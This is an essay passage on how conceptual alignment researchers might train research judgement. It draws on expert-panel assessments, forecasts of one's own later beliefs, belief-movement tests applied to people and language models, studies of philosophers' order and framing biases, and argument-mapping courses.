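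Wieman and Price's assessments present a realistic problem and someone else's flawed solution to it. The first questions are broad, to see what people notice unprompted, and later ones point to particular features. Wieman and Price intend the same tasks to serve as deliberate practice in Ericsson's sense when a teacher adds feedback. They score answers by comparing them with experts' answers, and they reject any question on which the experts are not consistent.

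Burkholder, Hwang and Wieman (2021), in *Supporting Authentic Problem-Solving Through a Cornerstone Design Course in Chemical Engineering*, gave such an assessment to 91 students at the beginning and end of a one-semester course. The students had to evaluate an intern's design for a chemical process. Three engineers with decades of experience had already done the same, and several of the scores compared the students' answers with theirs. The share of the students' criteria that at least one expert had also named rose from 15 to 25 per cent, and the share of their requests for information that at least one expert had also made rose from 39 to 59 per cent. The study had no control group, so the course may not account for all of the improvement.

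This study is unusually informative because the design also contained three real errors. One was a missing outlet, without which impurities would build up forever. Before the course, 1 per cent of the students noticed this, and afterwards 32 per cent did. They got no better at spotting the other two. When asked whether the design would work, 59 per cent wrongly said yes before the course and 64 per cent afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The students had come to think more like the experts, but as a group they were no better at judging whether the design would work.

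The experts' list also had gaps. By the end of the course more students mentioned energy use (52 per cent, up from 18) and reusing materials (59 per cent, up from 38). None of the three experts had named either as a criterion, so mentioning them lowered a student's score. Yet the assessment's list of possible improvements to the design includes recycling a by-product and using waste heat. A student who mentioned only safety would have scored 100 per cent on this measure, and adding energy would have lowered that to 50.

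### A panel for conceptual alignment

A script concordance test of sixty questions takes about an hour, so once someone had written the cases, fifteen alignment researchers could produce an answer key in a total of fifteen hours. That is much less time than individual mentoring takes. Choosing the fifteen is harder, because leading researchers disagree about the field's foundations, including which questions are worth asking.

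If the organisers followed Wieman and Price, they would discard every question that divided the panel. They could keep questions about whether a definition covers a case it shouldn't, but they would probably lose most questions about whether the definition is worth having, which are the ones trainees most need feedback on.

Klein and Borders instead began with eight experts and excluded five, all with extensive combat experience, because their answers did not fit the trust-building outlook. They had some independent grounds, since the five had little experience working cooperatively with civilians. Alignment has no comparable record of success to justify such exclusions. An organiser who thinks a theory of agency is essential could exclude everyone who considers it a distraction, and trainees would learn to match the remaining panellists just as easily.

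Keeping every panellist and giving partial credit has a drawback too, because the best answer can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose a trainee is considering defining a machine's goal as whatever its behaviour maximises, and then learns that any behaviour maximises something. Even a rock could be said to maximise staying where it is. Seven panellists answer −2 because they think this makes the definition empty, six answer 0 because they had always meant to count only simple goals, and two answer −1. A trainee gets 1 for −2, 0.86 for 0 and 0.29 for −1, so the middle position scores lowest. If two of the seven were replaced by people who would answer 0, then 0 would become the best answer, even though the definition had not changed.

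ShadowBox suits such cases better because the trainee also reads the minority's reasons. An organiser could go further and report each school of thought separately instead of combining them into one score. Trainees could give their own answer, then predict how each school would answer and why. A trainee who predicts accurately has learned something useful about the field and can score well without adopting anyone's view.

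The choice of questions also matters. When Klein and his colleagues used ShadowBox with child protection workers, people mostly answered questions about what to do next by repeating the official guidelines. Questions about which cues to monitor separated the highly skilled from the rest much more sharply. An alignment trainer might learn more by asking which objection to a definition is most serious than by asking which project to start. In either case, trainees choose from a list someone else wrote, so they practice judging framings but not generating them.

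Learning to match a panel can make people more accurate if the panel is good. Klein and Borders cite a 1950 study in which Benjamin Bloom and Lois Broder gave struggling college students records of successful students thinking aloud about difficult multiple-choice questions. The struggling students worked out for themselves what the others did differently, and their scores went up. Those questions had right answers, so the successful students could be identified by how many they got right, but nobody can select an alignment panel that way.

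Evidence from real work would be more convincing, but no published study seems to have shown that trainees do their jobs better after coming to match a ShadowBox panel more closely. Klein and Borders called the connection uncertain and hoped to test it on nurses moving from university into hospitals.

An alignment trainer could at least use planted errors, as in the chemical engineering assessment. Some cases would contain an argument with a definite flaw, such as a strategy for eliciting latent knowledge with a known counterexample, and the trainees would not know which ones. After a few months, the trainer could see whether the trainees whose judgments had moved closest to the panel's were also finding more of the flaws. If they were not, they would probably have learned the panel's opinions without getting better at judging arguments.

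## Predicting one's own later judgement

Matching a panel teaches trainees what other people think, and those people may be wrong. Trainees can instead predict their own later judgement and score the prediction against it. Suppose a trainee spends ten minutes on a proposed definition of deception and gives a 70 per cent probability that it is worth building on. They also forecast that they will give 60 per cent after a week's work on it. After that week, they give 40 per cent. They score the forecast by squaring the error, (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04, where 0 is perfect.

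The exercise doesn't require anyone to know whether the definition is worth building on, so it works for questions without an accepted answer, such as whether a framing is worth working on for a year. Waiting a week for feedback is slow, but trainees can also compare a two-minute impression with their view after an hour.

It isn't obvious that learning to predict yourself makes your judgements any better. The argument that it does comes from probability theory.

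### Foreseeable changes of mind

A coherent reasoner's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a trainee thinks a claim is 60 per cent likely to be true. They see a 25 per cent chance that a week's work will turn up a serious objection, which would lower their probability to 15 per cent. If no objection turns up, their probability has to rise to 75 per cent, because

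0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.60

The trainee can be sure that their estimate will change, but they shouldn't expect it to rise or fall on average. If they do, they already have a reason to adjust it now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, using the witch trials described by the confessor Friedrich Spee as his example. Accusers took a woman's flight as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. If they would become surer whatever she did, they should have been that sure before she did anything, so her behaviour was not evidence of guilt. Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in 2023. Many people became much more worried about AI when they tried GPT-4. That is reasonable if GPT-4 surprised them, but not if they had expected a model that good and could have predicted their own reaction.

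The rule is compatible with the fact that evidence tends to lead people towards the truth, though the two can seem to conflict. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* shows this with an example. Someone gives two hypotheses 50 per cent each and is about to see some data. On average, their probability for the first hypothesis will rise to 60 per cent if it is true and fall to 40 per cent if it is false. They consider both cases equally likely, so their expectation stays at 50 per cent.

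*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* argues that a long drift in one direction need not be a mistake either. Suppose a politician will win an election in ten days unless he makes a gaffe, and has a 93.3 per cent chance of getting through each day without one. Each day without a gaffe raises his chance of winning a little, from 50 per cent to about 54 after the first day and eventually to 100. On any morning, an observer can predict that it will probably rise, but the small chance of a fall to zero exactly balances the likely small gain. A researcher who searches for a counterexample day after day without finding one is in a similar position. Trainees should therefore forecast the average of the judgements they might later hold, which can differ from the most likely one.

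People doing conceptual work often change their minds by thinking, without seeing new evidence, and they can't be expected to foresee the result of an argument they haven't worked through. A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* suggests that a reasoner with limited computing power can remove only the patterns in its beliefs that it can detect. The logical induction criterion is similar, since it protects only against traders whose strategies are quick to compute. A person who keeps records can detect a habit of overrating their own ideas, because the pattern is simple enough.

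### A log of twenty judgements

Suppose a trainee logs twenty ideas, ten of their own and ten from other people, and judges each again after a week.

| Ideas | First judgement | Judgements a week later (%) | Later average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainee's own | 70% each | 40, 80, 30, 60, 50, 90, 20, 60, 50, 40 | 52% |
| Other people's | 40% each | 30, 60, 20, 50, 40, 10, 70, 40, 30, 60 | 41% |

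The trainee changed their mind about eighteen of the twenty ideas, which is not a fault. The problem is that their confidence in their own ideas fell by an average of 18 points. With only ten such ideas, the true average fall could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 33 points, so it would be sensible for the trainee to start at perhaps 60 per cent confidence in their next idea and keep logging their judgements.

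If this trainee had forecast that all their ideas would stay at 70 per cent, their average squared error would have been 0.074. Forecasting 52 per cent would have reduced it to 0.042. A trainee who has learned this will be tempted to write "70 per cent now, 52 per cent next week". They can see within a minute that the two numbers are inconsistent, which gives them some feedback before the week is over.

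Trainees should decide in advance how to group their judgements, because someone who sorts the log under ten unrelated headings has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one "significant" bias by luck.

They should also distinguish whether a week's work will settle the matter from whether the answer they reach will be right. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same distinction when training language models to state their confidence. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and afterwards it estimates how likely the answer it gave is to be correct.

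### Too much movement

A trainee who writes down a probability every day produces a series of beliefs. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test for such a series that doesn't require knowing what evidence the person saw. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty at probability p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50 per cent and zero when the person is certain. For a coherent reasoner, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

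Take the path 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7. The movement is

0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.34

and the reduction in uncertainty is

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.04

This person has changed their mind a great deal and is hardly any surer than at the start.

A coherent reasoner could still have followed this path. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true. A trainee first looks for an easy counterexample, with a 37.5 per cent chance of finding one. If they find none, the claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, and they try to prove it, with a two-thirds chance of success. If the proof fails, the probability drops to 40 per cent. They then look for a harder counterexample, and if they find none, the probability rises to 70 per cent. The process can end in four ways: with an easy counterexample, a proof, a harder counterexample, or none of these.

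| Path | Chance | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0 | 37.5% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 41.7% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 8.9% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 | 11.9% | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Weighted average | | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The suspicious path comes up about one time in eight, and the averages match exactly.

A single series of probability estimates can be strong evidence of incoherence if it swings often enough. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, points out that ten swings from 20 per cent up to 30 and back should be very rare. A coherent reasoner at 20 per cent has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 30, since otherwise the average of their possible later estimates would exceed 20. Similarly, the chance of returning from 30 to 20 is at most seven-eighths. The chance of a full swing is therefore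 at most 7/12, and the chance of ten in a row is at most about half a per cent.

To see why the average over many paths reveals overreaction, take one step from p to q. Some algebra gives

movement − reduction = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A coherent reasoner expects q to equal p, so the average is zero. The average is positive when people above 50 per cent tend to lower their estimates later and people below it tend to raise them. Overreaction produces this pattern. If someone jumps from 50 to 80 per cent on evidence that justified only 65, later evidence will on average lower their estimate.

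In a 2019 draft of the article, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had made nearly 600,000 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. This excess was partly a personal trait, since people's scores in the first half of the year correlated with their scores in the second half at 0.23, and at 0.71 among those who had made more forecasts than average. A trainee could therefore use the test to discover such a habit, but would need a lot of data. In simulations of people who overweighted every piece of evidence by a fifth, the test detected the bias only 10 per cent of the time with ten paths, 23 per cent with thirty, and 62 per cent with a hundred.

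The log of twenty judgements had a total movement of 1.07 and a total reduction of 0.33. The excess of movement over reduction suggests overreaction, but Augenblick and Rabin advise using the test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take nearly sixty such judgements. Random variation in the answers also inflates the excess. If the trainee's mood shifts each answer by about 10 points in either direction, it adds an average of 0.02 per judgement, more than half of the 0.037 in this log. Judging each idea on two different days and averaging the answers would halve the amount added by mood, if the moods on the two days are independent.

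A person may also make opposite mistakes that cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Conceptual researchers mostly get weak evidence, such as a colleague's doubtful look or an analogy that seems to fit, and occasionally get strong evidence, such as a valid counterexample. It would be worth noting in the log whether weak or strong evidence prompted each change.

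### Fast judgements and slow ones

The theory is useful only if people's later judgements are partly predictable. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 26,000 judgements for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* to find out whether an algorithm could predict slow judgements from fast ones. They hoped to replace some slow judgements, such as a careful review of a lecture, with fast ones.

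More than 800 volunteers took part. In one task they estimated, without looking anything up, how likely it was that a statement was true, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes for a final answer. In the other task they judged whether politicians' statements were true. They could search the web, and the three stages lasted 30 seconds, 90 seconds, and six minutes.

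People often answered 50 per cent at first, then moved higher or lower as they thought. Confident first answers changed less. Slow answers were more accurate than first answers, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped.

The algorithms predicted people's slow answers only modestly better than a constant guess of 50 per cent. The best algorithm reduced the average squared error from 0.138 to 0.098 for the estimation task, and from 0.137 to 0.123 for the political statements. It used everyone's judgements on a question but did not use information about who had made them. Differences between people were so hard to distinguish from noise that the more accurate two-thirds might all have been equally good. Most people had answered only a handful of questions, so a trainee would also need a long log to learn anything specific to their own judgement.

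Predicting that everyone would end up fully confident in the true answer gave errors of 0.216 and 0.242, much worse than guessing 50 per cent. People were still far from the truth after a few minutes' thought, so someone who predicts their own later judgement well may be predicting a mistake.

Evans and colleagues call their dataset problematic and recommend using tasks that need more thinking, where a little extra work slightly improves the answer. They also asked researchers to judge how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, a task much closer to research taste, but got too few responses. Ought, which ran the web app, offered to show users whether their accuracy and calibration improved with practice. The 2018 report gives no results on this, and its volunteers never forecast their own later answers.

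### Forecasting a researcher's conclusions

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a project in which Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking claims in non-fiction books, forecast her own later judgements. She chose ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, including one that Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe did. She spent three minutes on each claim and gave a range for the probability she would assign it after ten more hours of research. Other people then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes' work. She later spent six hours investigating eight of the claims, chosen at random.

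Her own predictions were poor. Their average score was about −4, roughly the score for giving a 5 per cent chance to an event that then happens. The combined forecast of nineteen people from the organisers' network scored −0.5, the equivalent of giving that event a 70 per cent chance. Workers recruited online, who weren't told whose judgement they were predicting, did about as badly as she had.

This comparison calls for caution because the nineteen had several weeks and, by the organisers' estimate, spent about half an hour on each claim, while Van Nostrand spent three minutes. Combining their forecasts also widened the range, and the organisers suspect that much of the gain came from this. If so, her main mistake was being too sure of what she would think later. A trainee could practise correcting this by giving ranges meant to contain their later probability 80 per cent of the time, then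 counting how often they do.

To keep the forecasts from influencing her conclusions, the organisers showed her the forecasters' sources and factual points while she worked, but not their predictions or opinions. When she later saw everything, she changed none of her answers. She reread her notes a week later and judged most of the claims again, and the organisers found her highly consistent. They still warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who predict that a fact will persuade her can also give her that fact.

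They suggest that junior researchers could use the same set-up to show that they can predict senior ones. A trainee would then be predicting a mentor's answer, which has all the problems of learning somebody else's taste. Van Nostrand's three-minute forecasts are closer to what the trainee needs, but they come from one person and cover only eight claims, and nobody tested whether she could learn to make better ones.

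### What language models do when they think longer

Researchers have recently applied these tests to language models, which can make thousands of judgements in a day. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason step by step about future events, contested moral and political opinions, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read each step and estimated how strongly the reasoning favoured a yes. He and colleagues then measured how far the current belief predicted the next change:

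change in belief = M × current belief + constant + error

For a coherent reasoner, M is zero. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise further, relative to low ones.

M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for future events, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. When M is 0.1, the gap between a 90 per cent belief and a 40 per cent belief widens by about 5 points at every step. In forecasting, models with a larger M made less accurate predictions. He et al. did not establish this link for papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

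Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. Average M was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction, and 0.082 when they were told to defend the initial view. These models are now old, but a trainee who only resolves to be open-minded may do no better.

The human forecasters made the opposite error from the models, changing their forecasts too much and then moving back. One likely reason is that the forecasters were reacting to news, while the models were reacting only to their own reasoning. A trainee who spends a week alone with an idea is more like the models in this respect.

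*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both M and the movement test to AI agents and corrects for noise in the measured beliefs. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) comes closest to the trainee's exercise. It asks models to predict the probabilities that their "future self" will give about an ethical dilemma after careful reasoning, then has them do the reasoning and compares the predicted probabilities with the ones they give.

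### Scoring well without learning anything

The easiest way to score perfectly is never to change your mind. A trainee who is 90 per cent confident in a bad framing, predicts they will still be 90 per cent confident in a week, and then is, has made no forecasting error. They also pass the movement test, because their belief movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that someone who ignores evidence can pass. The same problem applies to models. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) aims to stabilise models' beliefs by making their successive answers satisfy the expected-revision rule, but a model could satisfy it completely by always repeating its first answer.

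Adding some questions with known answers closes much of this loophole. Suppose a stubborn trainee stays 90 per cent confident in each of ten claims, and five turn out to be false. If we add the truth as the final entry in each path, movement is 0.01 for a true claim and 0.81 for a false one, an average of 0.41. Uncertainty falls by only 0.09 per claim, so the stubbornness is easy to detect. Strategies for eliciting latent knowledge, with their counterexamples hidden, would also work as test questions, though they wouldn't show whether the trainee is stubborn about which problems matter.

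Making a forecast may also discourage revision. Someone who has written "60 per cent next week" can score well by settling on 60, and may do so without noticing. A colleague should keep the forecasts, and the trainee should make the second judgement on a fresh sheet, with the ideas in a new order and the first numbers hidden. This makes deliberate matching harder, though trainees will remember some of their answers. They should still review their reasoning, but only after the second judgement.

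Trainees could test whether forecasting has this effect on them. They would record a first judgement for forty ideas but write a forecast for only twenty, chosen at random. If they later change their minds much less about those twenty, forecasting is keeping them from revising their judgements.

The third difficulty is that later judgements are not always better. *Decreasing accuracy through learning* argues that even learning something true can make a person's beliefs less accurate. For example, a trainee who learns that a respected researcher likes a definition may reasonably become more confident that it is useful, even though it is useless.

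Two experiments on AI suggest that more thought helps when it brings in new information. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked AI forecasters while they looked things up. On 229 questions, one model's average squared error fell from 0.200 at its first recorded belief to 0.160 at its last, though it changed little in the final quarter of the research. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) had a model that handles images and text answer a question repeatedly, with its earlier reasoning in view but no new information. After one round, its confidence in its answer was almost total, but its accuracy had not improved.

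This weakens the argument from probability theory. Suppose a trainee's log shows that their confidence in their own ideas rises by 15 points after a week. Perhaps their first judgements were too timid, and they should start higher. Or they may grow attached to whatever they work on, and their first judgements were better. The log would look the same in both cases. Under the rule, a person should adopt a foreseeable view now only if their later self will have learned something, so someone who expects a charming colleague to talk them into an opinion has no reason to adopt it in advance. Newcomers to a research group can probably predict that in a year they will think more highly of the group's approach. They will think so partly because they understand it better and partly because their friends believe in it.

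An outside critic can help tell these explanations apart. For a random half of the ideas, someone who hasn't seen the trainee's numbers could spend an hour looking for flaws and tell the trainee what they found before the second judgement. If confidence rises by 15 points on the ideas the trainee considered alone but falls on those the critic examined, attachment is the more likely explanation. The critic should come from outside the trainee's circle. When He and colleagues had each model debate a copy of itself, M was no longer clearly different from zero in forecasting, but it stayed positive in all eighteen set-ups for judging papers.

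## How philosophers are trained, and what the training changes

Philosophy students get criticism from other people, which a trainee with a private log lacks. Teachers mark their essays, seminar audiences attack their arguments, and later referees reject their papers. But they get almost no feedback from outcomes, because no later event shows whether a definition of knowledge was right. Philosophy is therefore a long-running example of conceptual training almost entirely by criticism, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about what the training changes.

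### Whether philosophers have expert intuitions

Many philosophical arguments depend on a verdict about an imaginary case. Philosophers call such a verdict an intuition. *Why Don't Philosophers Do Their Intuition Practice?* (Andow 2018) gives an example from Richard Sylvan, who wanted to refute the principle that people may do as they wish if they harm no other human and are unlikely to harm themselves irreparably. Sylvan imagined the last person alive after a worldwide collapse, who painlessly destroys every animal and plant within reach. The principle permits this, but Sylvan expected readers to find it wrong and so to reject the principle.

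Experimenters then found that people's intuitions about a case can vary with things that should make no difference, such as its wording. Defenders of the method replied that the people in these experiments were mostly untrained in philosophy, and that philosophers presumably have better intuitions about knowledge or morality, just as chess masters have better intuitions about chess than beginners do. This reply is known as the expertise defence.

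Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, examined the defence using research on expertise. Real experts are common in fields such as weather forecasting, livestock judging and chess, where learners see a vast number of cases and get quick, clear feedback on each. Philosophical training offers nothing like this, so Weinberg and colleagues considered three other things it might provide: better concepts for sorting cases, mastery of established theories, and practical skill with hypothetical situations. They found no good reason to think any of these protects philosophers from the errors that lay people make. People are also bad at guessing who will develop expertise and in what circumstances, so philosophers can't just assume they have it.

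Steve Clarke later drew a stronger conclusion from the same research, that philosophers are very unlikely to have accurate intuitions. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack soon finds out whether it happens, but a philosopher with an intuition about what knowledge is can't look up the answer to check it.

In *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, Bach replies that the research covers the wrong tasks. The experts in these studies had to predict events, intervene in them, or sort things into categories somebody else had fixed, whereas philosophers mostly try to work out what the categories should be. In one experiment that critics of expertise rely on, people sort cards by a rule that only the experimenter knows, such as "blue triangles go to the left", and they make no progress unless the experimenter tells them when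 they are right.

Many of the experts who did badly also did so only in comparison with a formula. In Pennsylvania, a formula with three variables (previous convictions, type of offence and broken prison rules) predicted reoffending better than a four-stage expert review of prisoners being considered for parole. But somebody first had to realise that those three variables mattered. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, a severe critic of expert judgement, thought that experts' contribution was knowing what to look for. That knowledge is close to problem framing, so Bach's point is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train it. Still, philosophers have no record like the reoffending rates that criminologists could use to check their choice of variables.

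Bach suggests that philosophers get another kind of feedback, from how coherent, simple and unifying a theory is. A student can learn from this to build more coherent theories. It is less clear that the theories will be true, since Kahneman and Klein warn that coherence produces confidence whether or not the underlying information is good. Bach gives good reason to reject Clarke's conclusion, but Weinberg and colleagues claimed only that nobody had shown philosophers' intuitions to be expert, and that still holds.

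Other philosophers think their expertise lies in handling arguments. Andow points out that students practise writing essays, checking whether arguments are valid and drawing out the consequences of claims, but never practise giving verdicts on a list of cases. Andow thinks they get some indirect feedback when other people's verdicts corroborate their intuitions, and probably improve a little. But the feedback is rarely fast or unambiguous, so they should need more practice than people in other fields, and they do none. This would not trouble Cappelen, who denies in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions* that philosophers characteristically use intuitions as evidence. A post in The Brains Blog's *Forming Impressions* series takes the middle position that much of philosophy consists of people reasoning each other into better intuitions.

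Some evidence suggests that philosophers are good at arguments. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn found in 1991 that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than her comparison groups, which included schoolteachers. In 2010 Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found that philosophers did better than others on short mathematical puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Neither result shows that the training is responsible, since people who already argue well may be more likely to choose philosophy. One study found that forty hours of lectures on formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a standard logic puzzle.

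### The same cases in a different order

It is easy to measure whether a philosopher's verdicts are stable, although nobody can measure whether they are correct. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested stability with two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and Jane can save them only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In the other, Vicki can save the five by flipping a switch that sends the boxcar down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. The experimenters varied the order of the two versions and asked participants to rate each act on a seven-point scale.

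According to Cushman and Greene (2011), about 280 philosophers with graduate degrees took part, along with other academics and people outside universities. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the share of each group who rated pushing and switching the same.

| Group | Switch shown first | Push shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
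| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics (91 people) | 50% | 75% |

The order matters because people have firm opinions about pushing and looser ones about switching. People who have just condemned the push tend to rate the switch lower to match, but people who have just accepted the switch rarely rate the push higher. The gap for philosophers is 19 percentage points, so at least roughly one in five would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order. The share could be higher if some people shifted in the opposite direction and offset others.

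The order also affected whether philosophers endorsed a general principle, the doctrine of double effect. It holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw the push case first. They seem to have adjusted their view of the principle to fit their verdicts on the cases, which the order had influenced.

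Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, looked for conditions under which the effect would shrink. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used trolley cases and a well-known test of framing in which a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. Some participants read that Programme A would save 200 people for certain, while Programme B had a one in four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. Others read the same options described by how many people would die.

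When the description was about deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when it was about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. At least 47 in every 100 philosophers would therefore have chosen differently if they had read the other wording.

Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the cases, called themselves experts on them, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Depending on the order of the cases, 26 or 56 per cent of ethics specialists rated the two trolley acts the same, compared with 42 or 52 per cent of other philosophers.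 The larger shift among specialists could be due to chance. Unlike in earlier work, the order barely changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59 and 62 per cent).

Critics have questioned whether these shifts are errors. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that people may learn something from the first case that properly changes their view of the second. Schwitzgebel thinks experts are unlikely to learn much from another trolley problem. Horne and Livengood's objection doesn't apply to the 47-point framing effect, because that figure comes only from the first scenario of this kind that each person saw. A better objection to calling that effect an error is that both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who has no preference between them can choose based on the wording without making a mistake. It is hard to believe that nearly half of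 all philosophers were indifferent, but the researchers didn't ask them whether they were.

Regina Rini was puzzled that the order of the trolley cases affected philosophers who already knew them, since they should have remembered their verdicts. Peter Singer, for example, wouldn't need to work out whether it is consistent to rescue a drowning child and give nothing to the poor, because he has defended an answer for decades. Rini suspects that many of the philosophers had no settled verdict, which does no harm if they don't build theories on one. The 2015 study tried to check this by asking them whether their opinions were stable, but Rini doubts the answers because few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable.

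Other biases persist in philosophers. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers, like other people, judged an act differently when they imagined doing it themselves, though the two groups' verdicts shifted in opposite directions. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found that personality still helped to predict the views of people with verifiable expertise on free will.

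Later studies are slightly more favourable to the experts. Horvath and Wiegmann (2016) argue that a direct defence of expert intuition has to show that it differs from lay intuition, is better, and agrees with the consensus in the field. In their experiments on knowledge, specialists did better than lay people in some respects. But when asked about someone who sees the only real barn among many fakes, the specialists tended to say that the person knows there is a barn ahead, which contradicts the textbook verdict. In a later study, described in their Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, they tested ethicists for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of these biases and had a slight advantage over lay people in some cases.

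None of these studies followed people through their training, but they suggest that years of philosophy have little effect on how stable people's verdicts about cases are, since the 2015 study was large enough to detect a fairly small difference between philosophers and other academics. A conceptual alignment researcher who tests a definition of deception against a series of examples could be just as sensitive to their order. A research group could test this by giving half its members the examples in reverse order.

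### Mapping arguments

Schwitzgebel and Cushman conclude that training with feedback may be a more promising way to reduce bias than logic, reflection or knowledge of the biases. Nobody seems to have developed such training for verdicts on cases, but teachers of critical thinking have developed it for arguments.

They use argument maps, diagrams in which each claim has its own box and lines connect it to whatever supports or opposes it. A simple exercise comes from van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004), in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*. Somebody wrote on the internet that one state declares war on another, that Al Qaeda isn't a state, and that the United States therefore hasn't declared war on it. A good map would look like this:

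- **Conclusion:** The United States has not declared war on Al Qaeda.
  - **Because** (one reason, made up of two claims):
    - States declare war only on other states.
    - Al Qaeda is not a state.

The marker looks at the structure first. The table applies common errors from a later mapping course at Princeton to this exercise.

| What the student draws | What the marker points out |
|---|---|
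| The two claims as separate reasons | Neither supports the conclusion alone. If states could declare war on anybody, it wouldn't matter that Al Qaeda isn't one. |
| "Al Qaeda is not a state" as support for the claim about states | It gives no reason to believe that states declare war only on other states. |
| The first claim without "only" | The argument needs this assumption, although the writer left it out. |
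| An extra box about Al Qaeda's attacks | The argument works without it. |

*Handy hints for making arguments*, a guide for students, adds rules that a marker can also apply, such as leaving out background material and always using the same words for the same thing. The student then judges how good the argument is. The first claim is the weak point here. It is more plausible if "declare war" means a formal legal act than if it includes a president's speech.

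This feedback is accurate even though it doesn't settle whether the United States was at war. The student and the marker can both check whether two claims belong together by deleting one and asking whether the other still supports the conclusion. In an essay, a word like "moreover" can make this kind of mistake hard to see. Twardy, who tried the method as an outsider, found in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (2003) that maps often showed exactly where students were going wrong, which made the errors much easier to fix.

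### What the mapping courses achieved

Van Gelder and colleagues designed their twelve-week course at the University of Melbourne around Ericsson's account of deliberate practice. Exercises went from simple to complex, with enough at each stage for students to keep practising until they had mastered that stage. One lecturer taught about 150 students, so there was little individual coaching. Students compared their argument maps with model answers, and tutors commented on selected homework.

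Over two years, 232 students took a multiple-choice test of critical thinking before and after the course. Their average score rose from 18.8 to 22.4 out of 34, a gain of 0.80 standard deviations. The study had no control group. From earlier studies, van Gelder and colleagues estimated that first-year students gain about 0.3 standard deviations in a semester without the course, which leaves about 0.5 attributable to it.

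The software recorded what students did, which is rare in research on practice. Students with usable records averaged ten hours of mapping, and their hours correlated with improvement at 0.31. Every six extra hours went with about one more correct answer. The same trend predicts a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations for a student who did no mapping, close to the 0.3 expected without the course. This fits the idea that practice caused the extra gain, but keener students may both practise more and learn more from everything else.

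Students' estimates of their weekly hours correlated at only 0.22 with the computer's record, partly because the estimates covered all their work for the course and the computer recorded only mapping. The low correlation still casts doubt on the 0.6 reliability that Ericsson and Harwell assumed for people's memories of practice years earlier.

Van Gelder (2006), in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, complains that outsiders who test the method usually leave out the heavy practice and then fail to get the results. That may be true, but the complaint is open to the same charge of circularity that critics make against deliberate practice in general. A controlled study with far more practice is a better answer.

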